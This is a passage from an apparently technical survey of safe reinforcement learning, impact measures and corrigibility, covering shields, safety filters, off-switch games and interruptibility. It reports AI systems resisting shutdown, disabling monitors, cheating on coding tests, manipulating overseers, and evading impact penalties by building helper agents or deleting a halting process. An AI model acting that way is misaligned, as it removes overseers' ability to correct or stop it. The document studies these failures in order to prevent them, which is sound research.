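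A cautious fallback can also stop an agent from finishing its task. For example, a robot that halts in front of every obstacle never gets around one. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a planner that searches a few steps ahead for the most rewarding recovery route. The original fallback must be able to recover from every state on that route, and it takes over if the planner finds no route, so the induction argument still holds. On 13 test tasks, this shield intervened 76% less often than ordinary model predictive shielding, and returns were 29% higher. The computation needed for planning grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the planner can search only a short way ahead.

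### Learning under a filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not make an agent worse at its task, although engineers have often assumed that it does. The theorem covers a *perfect* filter, which intervenes only when an action could take the system out of the largest controlled invariant set. It assumes that every training run starts inside that set, that the environment and the rewards do not change over time, and that the rewards are bounded. Under these conditions, the agent never fails during training. A learning method that would converge without the filter also converges with it, and if it finds the best policy in the filtered environment, the agent and filter together earn as much reward as the best safe policy.

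The theorem holds because the filter can be treated as part of the environment. The filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the best safe policy is still available. It also makes every unsafe policy safe, so no policy can earn more by taking unsafe actions. The theorem applies to the agent and the filter together. Without the filter, the agent's policy may be unsafe, because no unsafe action went ahead during training for the agent to learn from.

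Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car, with two tasks and five training runs for each. One filter simulated the proposed action followed by a fallback that ended with the car at rest, and recorded no violations in any run. The other relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred under two training methods without a filter. With either filter, the final returns matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods. Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense, so these results are consistent with the theorem but do not show how much a more restrictive filter would reduce reward.

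On real hardware, a safety filter can make a robot measurably less successful at its task. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, trained a robot hand to turn objects such as a knife and a wineglass into requested positions without dropping them. Their filter is a neural network that adjusts the hand's movements, and the operator can set how strongly it does so. When the hand used motion-capture cameras, the filter reduced the number of drops from 16 to 4, but the share of positions reached also fell, from 95.2% to 91.5%. With only a camera on the wrist, drops fell from 88 to 46. A learned filter does not guarantee safety, but the hand has too many joints and points of contact for exact methods to be practical.

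### What the guarantee depends on

The induction argument is only as good as the model of the surroundings. Alshiekh and colleagues make this explicit in their game, where the agent wins automatically if the environment does something the model excludes. Their shield therefore guarantees nothing once the model is wrong. A wrong model usually produces a difference between the predicted and the observed next state, as with the weak brakes. Engineers can check for such differences continuously, long before the system needs its fallback.

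Engineers can also learn the model from data and allow for its errors. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) requires each state to be recoverable with high probability and adds up the risks of the steps. If each step has a one-in-a-million risk, the total risk over 10,000 steps is at most 1%. Over a million steps, this bound reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything, so a long-running system needs a much smaller risk per step.

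The fallback also has to work when the shield switches to it. A well-trained agent rarely triggers the fallback, so a fault in the fallback can go unnoticed for months and then cause the first intervention to fail. Regular tests can catch such faults, but they have to take place in states where a failed test would do no harm.

The agent must not be able to disable the shield. If it disables the shield, the record will contain no interventions, just as it would if the agent had behaved perfectly. An operator can distinguish the two cases by sending the shield a proposal that it should block. To prevent tampering, engineers can run the shield on hardware or under a user account that the agent cannot control.

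A shield prevents only the failures that someone has listed. In one experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues shielded an agent playing a submarine game. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without rescued divers. The agent never broke either rule, but neither rule covered the enemies that could destroy the submarine. When the list is incomplete, accidents continue without counting as violations, so engineers need accident reports from outside the shield to find what the list is missing.

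### Agents built on language models

Some agents use a language model to choose actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or making payments. Other software can intercept each request before it takes effect, and this is an obvious place for a shield. Computer scientists use the term *runtime enforcement* for checking a program's behaviour while it runs and stopping it from breaking a rule. Heck and colleagues describe shielding as one form of runtime enforcement.

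Their shields require a complete model of where each action can lead and how likely each result is. Nobody has such a model of the internet or of a company's computers. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual way to shrink the problem, which is to compute the shield from an abstract model of only the parts of the environment that matter for safety. For an agent that makes payments, the model might need to include only the account balance and a list of approved recipients. Such a model is much harder to find for an agent that can run any code, because a single command can start a program that does anything the agent's permissions allow, and no checker can work out in every case what a program will do.

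The unsafe set can also be hard to define. A program can check whether a payment would overdraw an account or whether an intact copy of a database still exists. It cannot as easily check whether a message misleads its reader or reveals something told in confidence, because that depends on what the words mean to the reader. A developer can ask a second language model to judge this, but that makes the shield resemble the learned filter on the robot hand, which prevented many failures without guaranteeing safety. The agent might also learn, through training or repeated attempts, which wordings the judge wrongly approves.

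Stopping is often a suitable fallback for software, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave customers without either the old database or the new one. The shield needs a fallback that works from the middle of the task, such as restoring a backup. It could then let the agent delete the old database only if a tested backup exists where the agent cannot alter it. Each later step would have to preserve that backup, and the induction argument would then apply as it does to the car. No comparable fallback exists once someone has read a message, so the shield has to check the message before the agent sends it.

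Checking each request separately is not enough when small harms add up. If a shield limits each payment to £100, an agent can still spend £990 in ten payments of £99. A shield can prevent this by keeping a running total, much as Heck and colleagues' shields keep a record of risks. A running total is harder to keep for information, because several individually harmless answers can together reveal a secret, and the agent may give them in separate conversations. A shield that checks only one conversation relies on an assumption about what the agent says in the others.

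Shields work best for language-model agents with narrow permissions, countable resources and reversible actions. For a general assistant with access to email and a command line, a developer can enforce limits on particular actions, such as deleting backups or spending money. The developer still has to predict whether the assistant's other actions will be safe.

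## Measuring what an agent could do against what it will do

A shield needs a list of failures, and nobody can write a complete one for an assistant that writes email and runs commands. Researchers have therefore proposed graded measures, which rank states or actions from less to more worrying without drawing a sharp line between safe and unsafe. These measures still depend on assumptions about later conduct. Some score what the agent could do from a state, and others score what its policy will lead to.

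### The most disorder an agent could cause

One measure of potential comes from research on agents that do not maximise a reward. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) let the user specify a range of acceptable results instead, such as ten apples or oranges for at most a euro each. Many policies usually satisfy such a request, so the agent can choose among them based on safety.

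For that choice they suggest the *disordering potential* of a state, which is the greatest unpredictability the agent could cause from there, whether through an internal fault or on purpose. They measure unpredictability by the Shannon entropy of the sequence of future states, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the sequence that occurs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The entropy is 0 if one sequence is certain, and $\log 64$, or about 4.16 nats, if 64 sequences are equally likely.

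The calculation works backwards from the end of the task, in a model where no state can recur. Let $H(s)$ be the disordering potential of state $s$, with $H = 0$ wherever the task ends. After action $a$, the unpredictability still to come is

$$H(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[-\log P(s' \mid s,a) + H(s')\big].$$

If the agent takes each action with probability $p_a$, the total from $s$ is $\sum_a p_a\,[H(s,a) - \log p_a]$, where $-\log p_a$ accounts for the unpredictability of the choice itself. To find the largest total, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1, one uses a Lagrange multiplier. At the maximum, $H(s,a) - \log p_a - 1$ has to be the same for every action, so $p_a$ is proportional to $\exp H(s,a)$. Dividing by the sum $Z = \sum_a \exp H(s,a)$ turns these into probabilities. Then $H(s,a) - \log p_a$ equals $\log Z$ for every action, and so does the average:

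$$H(s) = \log \sum_a \exp H(s,a).$$

Suppose a robot can spend three steps in either of two rooms, where chance plays no part. The first room offers one action per step, so its disordering potential is $\log e^0 = 0$. The second offers four actions per step, each with a distinct result. Its potential is $\log 4$ with one step left, $\log(4 \times 4) = \log 16$ with two steps left, and $\log 64$, or 4.16 nats, on entry. A robot with a deterministic policy would follow a single path in either room, so the entropy of its actual conduct is 0 in both.

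The condition about distinct results matters because the formula counts the agent's choices as well as their effects. If all four actions in the second room did the same thing, the formula would still give $\log 64$, although only one sequence of states could occur.

Unpredictability is also only loosely related to harm. A robot that can either detonate a bomb or leave it alone has two possible futures, for a score of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. That is a sixth of the second room's score, even if the robot can only rearrange mugs there. The bomb scores so low partly because the model counts the explosion as one final state, although the debris could settle in countless ways. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) makes a similar objection to entropy-seeking agents, such as those in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022).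 Those agents maximise nearly the same quantity that Dima and colleagues treat as a warning sign. They avoid death because the model assigns it zero entropy, but a physically realistic model would assign it more entropy than life.

Dima and colleagues advise against simply minimising any such score. Their agent draws candidate actions at random, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(-\beta g)$, where $g$ is the score and $\beta$ sets how much it counts. If disordering potential were the only criterion, the agent would be 64 times as likely to pick the first room as the second with $\beta = 1$, and one and a half times as likely with $\beta = 0.1$. They report no experiments with this criterion.

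### How far from the start the agent will finish

Jobst Heitzig, a co-author of that paper, and his collaborators have also proposed *terminal state distance*, which is the expected distance between the agent's starting and final states, on a scale the designer chooses. The calculation again runs backwards, but it uses the probabilities that the agent's actual policy assigns to each action. Because it starts from the end, where no choices remain, it avoids the circularity that trapped the robot on the railway crossing.

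Suppose a robot carries an open pot of paint across the second room and back. It finishes where it started, so its terminal state distance is 0. Its disordering potential, however, counts every place where it could pour the paint. If the model includes a 1% chance of a stumble, and a ruined floor counts as a distance of 100, the expected distance is 1. If the modeller forgot about stumbling, the expected distance stays at 0. Terminal state distance also ignores anything that leaves no trace at the end.

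### Keeping other goals within reach

*Impact measures* compare the result of an action with a baseline, usually what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward for deviating from the baseline. If the penalty has the right weight, a robot will walk around a vase in its way but will still break eggs to make an omelette.

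A penalty for making the baseline state unreachable would be too crude, since breaking one vase would cost as much as breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead averages the loss over all states:

$$d(s, s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y} \max\big(R(s',y) - R(s,y),\, 0\big).$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $s'$ is the baseline, $|S|$ is the number of states, and $R(x,y)$ is how easily the agent could get from $x$ to $y$ if it tried its best. Pushing a box into a corner, where nobody can get it out, puts more states out of reach than pushing it along a wall, so the penalty is larger.

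*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalise any change in how well it could pursue them:

$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|.$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the value the agent could achieve for goal $i$ by taking action $a$ and then pursuing that goal as well as possible, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step. The agent will never pursue these goals. They stand in for what its designers wanted, on the assumption that an action that badly damages the agent's ability to achieve many goals probably does the same for the right one. The measure includes gains in ability as well as losses, which also makes it useful for designing agents that accept shutdown.

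The weight of the penalty, $\lambda$, is hard to set. In the experiments, reaching the target ended the episode, after which the agent could no longer pursue any goal. After scaling, the penalty for finishing was exactly $\lambda$ and the reward was 1, so an agent with $\lambda = 0.67$ gained 0.33 by finishing, while an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished.

### A future in which the agent does nothing

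The choice of baseline also creates incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop anything from changing. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, it took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may collect its reward and then put the vase back, because the vase breaks in the baseline. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removes both incentives, but it misses delayed effects, such as a vase breaking some time after the agent puts it on the belt.

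*Inaction rollouts* are meant to catch such delays. They compare a simulated future in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing with one in which it does nothing from the start. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and whose only auxiliary goal is to stay on. A one-step comparison penalises disabling the switch by 1, because an agent that waited could still disable it on the next step. An inaction rollout compares disabling the switch with waiting until shutdown, which gives a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 for their discount factor of 0.996.

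Both futures assume that the agent will do nothing from now on, which is usually false. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes. Compared with that outcome, spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty, while steering can incur one at every bend because it prevents the crash. A better baseline would assume that the driver follows the road, but this kind of baseline is hard to define for tasks in general.

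### The second robot

An agent might also exploit the assumption deliberately. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Stuart Armstrong describes a robot on a grid that earns a reward when any robot steps on a blue button. The penalty is based on the first robot's ability to reach a red button. The parts of a second robot lie beside the first.

With a one-step comparison, doing nothing never incurs a penalty. So the robot assembles its helper, programs it to stand still for two turns and then do whatever serves the robot's aims, and switches it on. None of these steps changes how quickly the robot itself could reach the red button, so none incurs a penalty. The robot then does nothing from then on, while the helper pursues the robot's aims without restriction.

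Rollouts make this harder, because they simulate what the helper does next. Armstrong's answer gives the helper a conditional program. The helper protects the builder's ability to reach the red button as long as the builder behaves as the rollout assumes, and is free once the builder does anything else. If the rollout assumes some activity, the builder can free the helper just by standing still. If it assumes inaction, standing still matches the assumption, and Armstrong accepts that the helper is then never completely free. In *(In)action rollouts* he suggests that the builder could release the helper with a tiny action, but a rollout that begins with that action might also show the released helper and lead to a penalty.

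A builder that keeps moving could do better. Suppose the helper acts freely while the builder moves, but puts everything back whenever the builder stops. The builder stops in every rollout, so the helper always puts everything back and the penalty stays small. In reality the builder never stops, so the helper never puts anything back. This works for any damage the helper could still repair.

The agent can also exploit measures of ability without a helper. In another version of the grid, the robot incurs a penalty for coming close to the red button, because it could then reach the button sooner, so it has to take a long detour. If it first makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can go straight past without penalty. Armstrong argues more generally that an agent can evade a penalty on its possible future actions by restricting those actions. A rule against gaining the *power* to press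 the button then becomes a weaker rule against pressing it.

A commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* objects that designers can choose auxiliary goals that a helper is bound to affect, such as reaching any state other than the one before its construction. Rollouts would then penalise building the helper. Armstrong replies that this penalty would also have to exceed the penalty for every other useful plan, and that building a helper could still carry the smallest total penalty, since a builder that then stays idle incurs no more. He worked out these strategies by hand, so they show what the penalties permit but not how readily a trained agent would discover it.

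### What researchers have tested

Most of the evidence comes from small grids. Turner and colleagues used five, in which the agent had to avoid, respectively, wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. Attainable utility preservation with rollouts succeeded in all five, relative reachability with a baseline in which the agent never acted succeeded in three, and ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in two. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five if it used their baseline and penalized gains, so the choice of baseline may matter more than whether the penalty measures reachable states or attainable goals. Each grid tests for one known flaw, so passing them all is a minimum requirement.

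Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which coloured cells live and die by simple rules. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. They counted disturbed green cells as side effects but did not tell the agent to protect them.

| Task | Side effects, compared with ordinary training | Reward, compared with ordinary training |
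|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | slightly higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | lower |
| Create grey cells while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

These results are good for a goal unrelated to green cells, but they vary a lot between tasks. On the three tasks without random new cells, a cruder penalty on every changed cell reduced side effects about as well or better, though it earned less reward. On the fourth, the agent with the cruder penalty usually earned no reward. When the researchers raised the weight of their own penalty far enough, the agent stopped moving.

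With language models, researchers have mostly kept the idea of a penalty and dropped the calculation of what the agent could achieve. For example, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) compares overseers' scores for an action with their scores for a cautious default. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes agents that grant each other favours that can harm an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the share that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours (70.5% instead of 77.5%). An automatic check that reported downstream errors seemed to help agents keep granting favours in safer ways.

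### Ability, conduct and the gap between them

A measure of potential penalises abilities that the agent needs. A robot with a fire hose can cause more disorder than one without, and so can a program with permission to edit files. If the penalty is heavy, the agent avoids acquiring such abilities or, as in SafeLife, does nothing. Disordering potential also does not reflect which futures are open. Krakovna and colleagues describe this weakness in *empowerment*, a related measure of an agent's control over its surroundings. Empowerment might not change if the agent destroyed one object and replaced it with another. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation can detect the loss of the original object.

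Measures of conduct don't penalize an agent for having useful abilities, but their accuracy depends on predicting what the agent will do. The robot with the paint has a terminal state distance of 0 until it stumbles in a way nobody modelled or somebody retrains it. Retraining would not change its disordering potential, which does not depend on its policy.

It can therefore help to calculate both kinds of measure on the same scale, as with the disordering potential and the entropy of the agent's own conduct. As with the probability of failure, predicting the agent's conduct matters only where the two measures differ, as they do in the room with four actions per step. Designers can sometimes narrow the gap without making the agent less useful. If the robot only has to carry the paint, they can seal the pot with a lid the robot cannot open.

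## Keeping an agent open to shutdown and correction

If people can switch an agent off, they can stop harm that nobody foresaw when designing it. An agent has *corrigibility* if it accepts and does not obstruct shutdown or correction by the people in charge. An agent's actions can affect its own off switch, and whether losing the switch counts as dangerous depends on what one assumes about the agent's later conduct.

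### "I would obey anyway"

Suppose a program manages a company's servers. It could free some memory by deleting the process through which the operators can halt it. It checks whether this would be unsafe, using a prediction of its own conduct:

1. If the operators ask the program to stop, it will stop.
2. The halting process makes a difference only if they ask and the program does not stop.
3. Therefore, deleting the halting process changes nothing.

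The conclusion follows from the premises. It also follows if the assessor assumes the best conduct, because the program could stop when asked. Only an assessor who assumes the worst conduct would call the deletion unsafe.

The first premise is a prediction, but the conclusion follows only if that prediction is certain. Let $r$ be the probability that the operators will need to stop the program, $q$ the probability that it then fails to stop when asked, and $L$ the resulting harm. If the halting process always works, deleting it adds an expected harm of $rqL$. With $r = 1\%$ and $L = 10{,}000$, that is $100q$. If the freed memory is worth 1, the deletion is worthwhile only if $q$ is below 1%. A program that is certain it will obey sets $q$ to 0 and deletes the process for any gain.

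An estimate of $q$ can also easily be too low if it comes from normal operation. Operators mostly need to stop a program when something has gone wrong with it, and the same fault may make it ignore them, even if it still predicts that it will obey. If the program has obeyed 1,000 test requests in normal operation, its failure rate there is probably below 0.3%. But if half the faults that lead to a real request also prevent the program from obeying, $q$ is 50% and the expected harm is 50.

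Obedience can depend on small details even without a fault. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. Three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Someone who tested only GPT-5, and only with that instruction, would have predicted perfect obedience.

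### Criteria for a corrigible agent

Obeying requests is only part of what Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, ask of an agent. In their account, a corrigible agent:

- tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage;
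- preserves their ability to correct it, even as it builds other agents or modifies itself.

The server program might meet the first criterion perfectly, but it breaks the last one when it deletes the halting process.

Soares and colleagues then looked for a utility function, the quantity an agent maximises, that would produce such conduct for a single shutdown button. If shutdown is worth less to the agent than carrying on, the agent has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If shutdown is worth more, the agent has a reason to get them to press it, perhaps by doing harm on purpose. *Utility indifference* removes both incentives by adding a compensation $f$ that makes the two cases equally valuable. Let $U_N$ be the utility for the normal task, $U_S$ a utility that rewards shutting down properly, and $a_1$ the action the agent takes before it learns whether anyone has pressed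 the button. The agent maximises $U_N$ if nobody presses it and $U_S + f(a_1)$ if somebody does, where

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed};\, a_1].$$

The agent shuts down when someone presses the button, because it can't change the compensation afterwards. But the expected utility of each first action is now $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a_1]$, so the agent chooses that action as though nobody will press the button.

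Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machines halt when someone presses the button would lower $U_N$ by 1. If machines that keep running lower $U_S$ by 1,000, the compensation rises by enough to cancel that loss, so the agent leaves the halting feature out to avoid losing the 1 unit of $U_N$. Like the server program, which predicts that it will obey, this agent places no value on a working switch, because it acts as though nobody will press the button.

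The same formula can also make an agent seek shutdown. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent a utility of 10 on heads and 0 on tails. If the agent only watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10 and the agent builds the arm.

Telling an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else isn't a solution either. Soares and colleagues point out that the agent might use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down.

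### The off-switch game

An agent can have its own reason to keep its off switch working if the people who control the switch know something the agent doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to veto it.

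Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and switching off is worth 0. A well-informed human vetoes the action exactly when it is harmful.

$$\text{act at once: } 0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-20) = 1 \qquad\qquad \text{wait: } 0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7$$

Waiting is better by 6, the expected harm that the veto prevents. This advantage depends on the human responding to the action's real value. If the human vetoed at random, waiting could never be better than both acting and switching off.

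Waiting can be the better choice even if the human sometimes makes mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth $7 - 13e$, which beats acting at once as long as $e$ is below 46%. If the robot is instead 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth $9.9 - 10.1e$, so the robot does better to bypass a human who errs more than 2% of the time. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, and loses something if the human might veto a good action by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that bypassing a human is sometimes right. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

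The danger comes from unjustified confidence. Suppose the robot puts the chance that the action is good at 99% when it is really 70%, and the human errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates that waiting for the human is worth 9.4 and acting is worth 9.7, so it acts. With the correct probability, waiting is worth 6.35 and acting is worth 1. Even a robot that knew exactly what the human wants would still need an off switch, because the human may have information about the world that the robot lacks.

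Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers an overconfident agent that treats both its goal and its own competence as settled, and so sees no benefit in being corrected. Even if its goal is human welfare, it sees a human veto only as a risk to its plans. Such an agent has no reason to destroy humanity, but it may have a reason to manipulate the few people who can shut it down. If it gives everyone's welfare equal weight, the welfare of 100 overseers among eight billion people counts for only one eighty-millionth of the total. By contrast, an agent that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes has a reason to keep the veto, and that reason does not weaken when there are fewer overseers.

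### Obedience and a working switch

The off-switch game assumes that a veto always takes effect once the robot has waited. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, separate the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking as long as possible. It first decides whether to manipulate the user. The user then makes a request $H$, where $H=0$ means "shut down". The chatbot decides whether to obey, and the result is $S$, where $S=0$ means that the chatbot and every program it has started have shut down.

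An agent can therefore decide to obey and still not shut down, because helpers it built earlier keep running. It can also refuse and shut down regardless, because someone pulls the plug. Carey and Everitt define *obedience* as

$$P^{\pi}(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1.$$

The "do" means that the assessor supposes a shutdown request whether or not the user would have made one. A weaker version requires only that the agent stop when a request does occur. A chatbot that manipulates its users so well that none of them ever asks it to shut down would satisfy the weaker version without ever having obeyed a request.

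Obedience is a property of the policy $\pi$. Under worst conduct, a switch counts as working if $S=0$ follows from $H=0$ whatever the agent decides, which is a property of the state. The server program treats its obedience as a substitute for a working switch, but the operators are better off with both. If the program disobeys 1% of the time and the switch independently jams 1% of the time, only one request in 10,000 fails. Having both doesn't protect against a single fault that makes the program disobey and delete the switch.

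Obedience also doesn't help if people never request shutdown at the right time. Carey and Everitt therefore call an obedient agent *shutdown instructable* if it also meets two conditions. It must ensure that the human is *vigilant*, meaning that the human requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse in expectation. It must also be *cautious*, meaning that shutting it down has an expected utility of at least zero. Without the second condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

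Together, these conditions guarantee that the agent does the human no harm on average. When carrying on would be worse than shutting down, the vigilant human asks the agent to shut down, and the obedient agent does so. In all other cases, carrying on is at least as good as shutting down. The average result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, which must have an average value of at least zero under the caution condition.

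Vigilance depends on the agent's actual policy, past and future. An overseer who cannot predict the agent can still be vigilant by always requesting shutdown, but then the agent is useless. If the agent is obedient and the switch works, people don't have to trust the agent's prediction of itself, but someone still has to predict the agent well enough to know when to use the switch.

Carey and Everitt also describe an agent that manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user says. If the agent works out what the user really values and shuts down whenever it should, its shutdown behavior is harmless. But the user has no control over the agent and could not correct it if it misjudged those values.

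### Five utilities in order of priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the single utility function with a weighted sum of five.

| Priority | Utility | How the agent scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting for the human, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off |
| 2 | Switch access | Loses points for any expected change in whether the switch works |
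| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if all its messages are true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Low impact | Loses points for changing how well other goals could be met, as in attainable utility preservation |
| 5 | Task | Its usefulness, between $-B$ and $B$ |

The weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ fall steeply. For example, Nayebi requires $\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$, so that waiting for approval outweighs anything the agent could gain from lying, side effects and the task combined. The main theorem shows that in a single round of the off-switch game, an agent that maximises the weighted sum always waits, tells the truth, keeps its impact to a minimum and only then pursues the task. The theorem assumes a known bound $B$ on the task utility and perfect maximisation, though a second theorem allows small errors. To show that the human also benefits, Nayebi adds Carey and Everitt's assumptions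 of vigilance and caution.

The second utility is meant to protect the switch. Nayebi counts the switch as working in a state if the agent waiting there and the human then choosing "off" leads to one of the shutdown states. This test assumes good conduct by the agent. In the game, the human gets a turn only if the agent waits, so a switch that passes the test cannot stop an agent that acts without asking.

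As written, it does not measure even that, because the set of shutdown states includes, by definition, every state that results from waiting and then "off". A state where the switch does not work therefore passes too, and the second utility never changes. An engineer could fix this by defining shutdown separately, for instance as none of the agent's processes running. To cover the worst possible conduct, "off" would also have to lead to shutdown whatever the agent had chosen to do.

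A further theorem extends the result to many rounds, provided each safety margin exceeds $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the first four weights plus $B\alpha_5$. The margin for low impact is smaller than $\alpha_4$, and $B_{\max}$ is larger than $4\alpha_4$, so the condition can hold only if $\gamma$ is below one ninth, which means the agent gives the next round less than a ninth of the weight of the present one. No choice of weights satisfies the condition with a common discount factor such as 0.99, so the theorem does not cover an agent that plans far ahead. Nayebi also assumes that every agent the original agent creates inherits the same five utilities, and proves that no general method can decide whether an altered agent will stay corrigible.

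### Learning from interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error may come to resist shutdown even though nobody gave it a reason to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in. Half its trips therefore earn nothing, so the average trip earns 0.5 and the robot learns to stay inside. Its designers wanted it to prefer the trips and tolerate the interruptions.

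Orseau and Armstrong represent an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's actions, as if someone took over the controls. Whether the agent learns to avoid interruptions depends on its learning rule. Forced actions do not affect Q-learning's estimates, which assume the best next action, but they do affect SARSA's, which use the action the agent actually takes next.

Their proof uses an agent that can earn 0.9 per step by staying in one state, or 1 per step by moving on to a second state where people may interrupt it. An interrupted step earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and moving on is worth 2 if no one interrupts. If people interrupt the agent at least half the time in the second state, moving on is worth less than 1.75. SARSA therefore learns to stay, while Q-learning continues to move on.

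SARSA's prediction is the accurate one, but its accuracy does harm because the agent learns where people take control of it and avoids those places. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by updating SARSA with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one, so that SARSA predicts what the agent would do if nobody interfered.

Their proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so interruptions must leave it some chance to explore, although that chance may shrink towards zero. They leave open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which include some commonly used to train language models. Q-learning ignores interruptions only if they appear in its data as changes to its own actions. If the robot's data instead record being carried indoors as a consequence of going outside, Q-learning too will learn to stay inside.

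An agent that ignores interruptions has no reason to prepare for them. Orseau and Armstrong note that if people interrupt an agent every night at 2 a.m., it should arrange its work so that the interruption does little damage. They suggest that getting an agent to do this may need a completely different solution.

### Rewarding an agent for accepting correction

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) lets the agent refuse correction without penalty. The reward for each action is the value that the agent's original goal would assign to taking that action while refusing all updates, including shutdown. The agent also receives a small bonus if it accepts updates.

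Suppose an agent can reach a target directly, which is worth 10 unless people shut it down on the way, as they will half the time. It can also make a detour to a button that blocks all shutdown requests, which lowers the value to 8. With a bonus of 0.1, the rewards are:

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
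| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Make the detour, refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Make the detour, accept shutdown | 8 | 8.1 |

Without the option to refuse, the agent would make the detour, because 8 is more than 5. After the transformation, it goes directly and accepts shutdown. It must also be *myopic*, meaning it maximises only the reward for its present choice. That reward already includes a forecast of the long-term results, so the agent has no further reason to protect its future.

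The trained agent always accepts, so it never shows the conduct being forecast. Hudson therefore suggests treating some acceptances as refusals during training, so that the forecasting part of the system can learn from what happens. The proof also assumes that outcomes depend on the agent's actions, not on its goal.

Hudson tested the idea by describing the transformed goal to three language models in a prompt. The models had to solve coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the models had the ordinary goal and knew that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time. They still cheated in 92% of cases with the transformed goal, because it makes a model accept correction but doesn't make it behave well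 beforehand.

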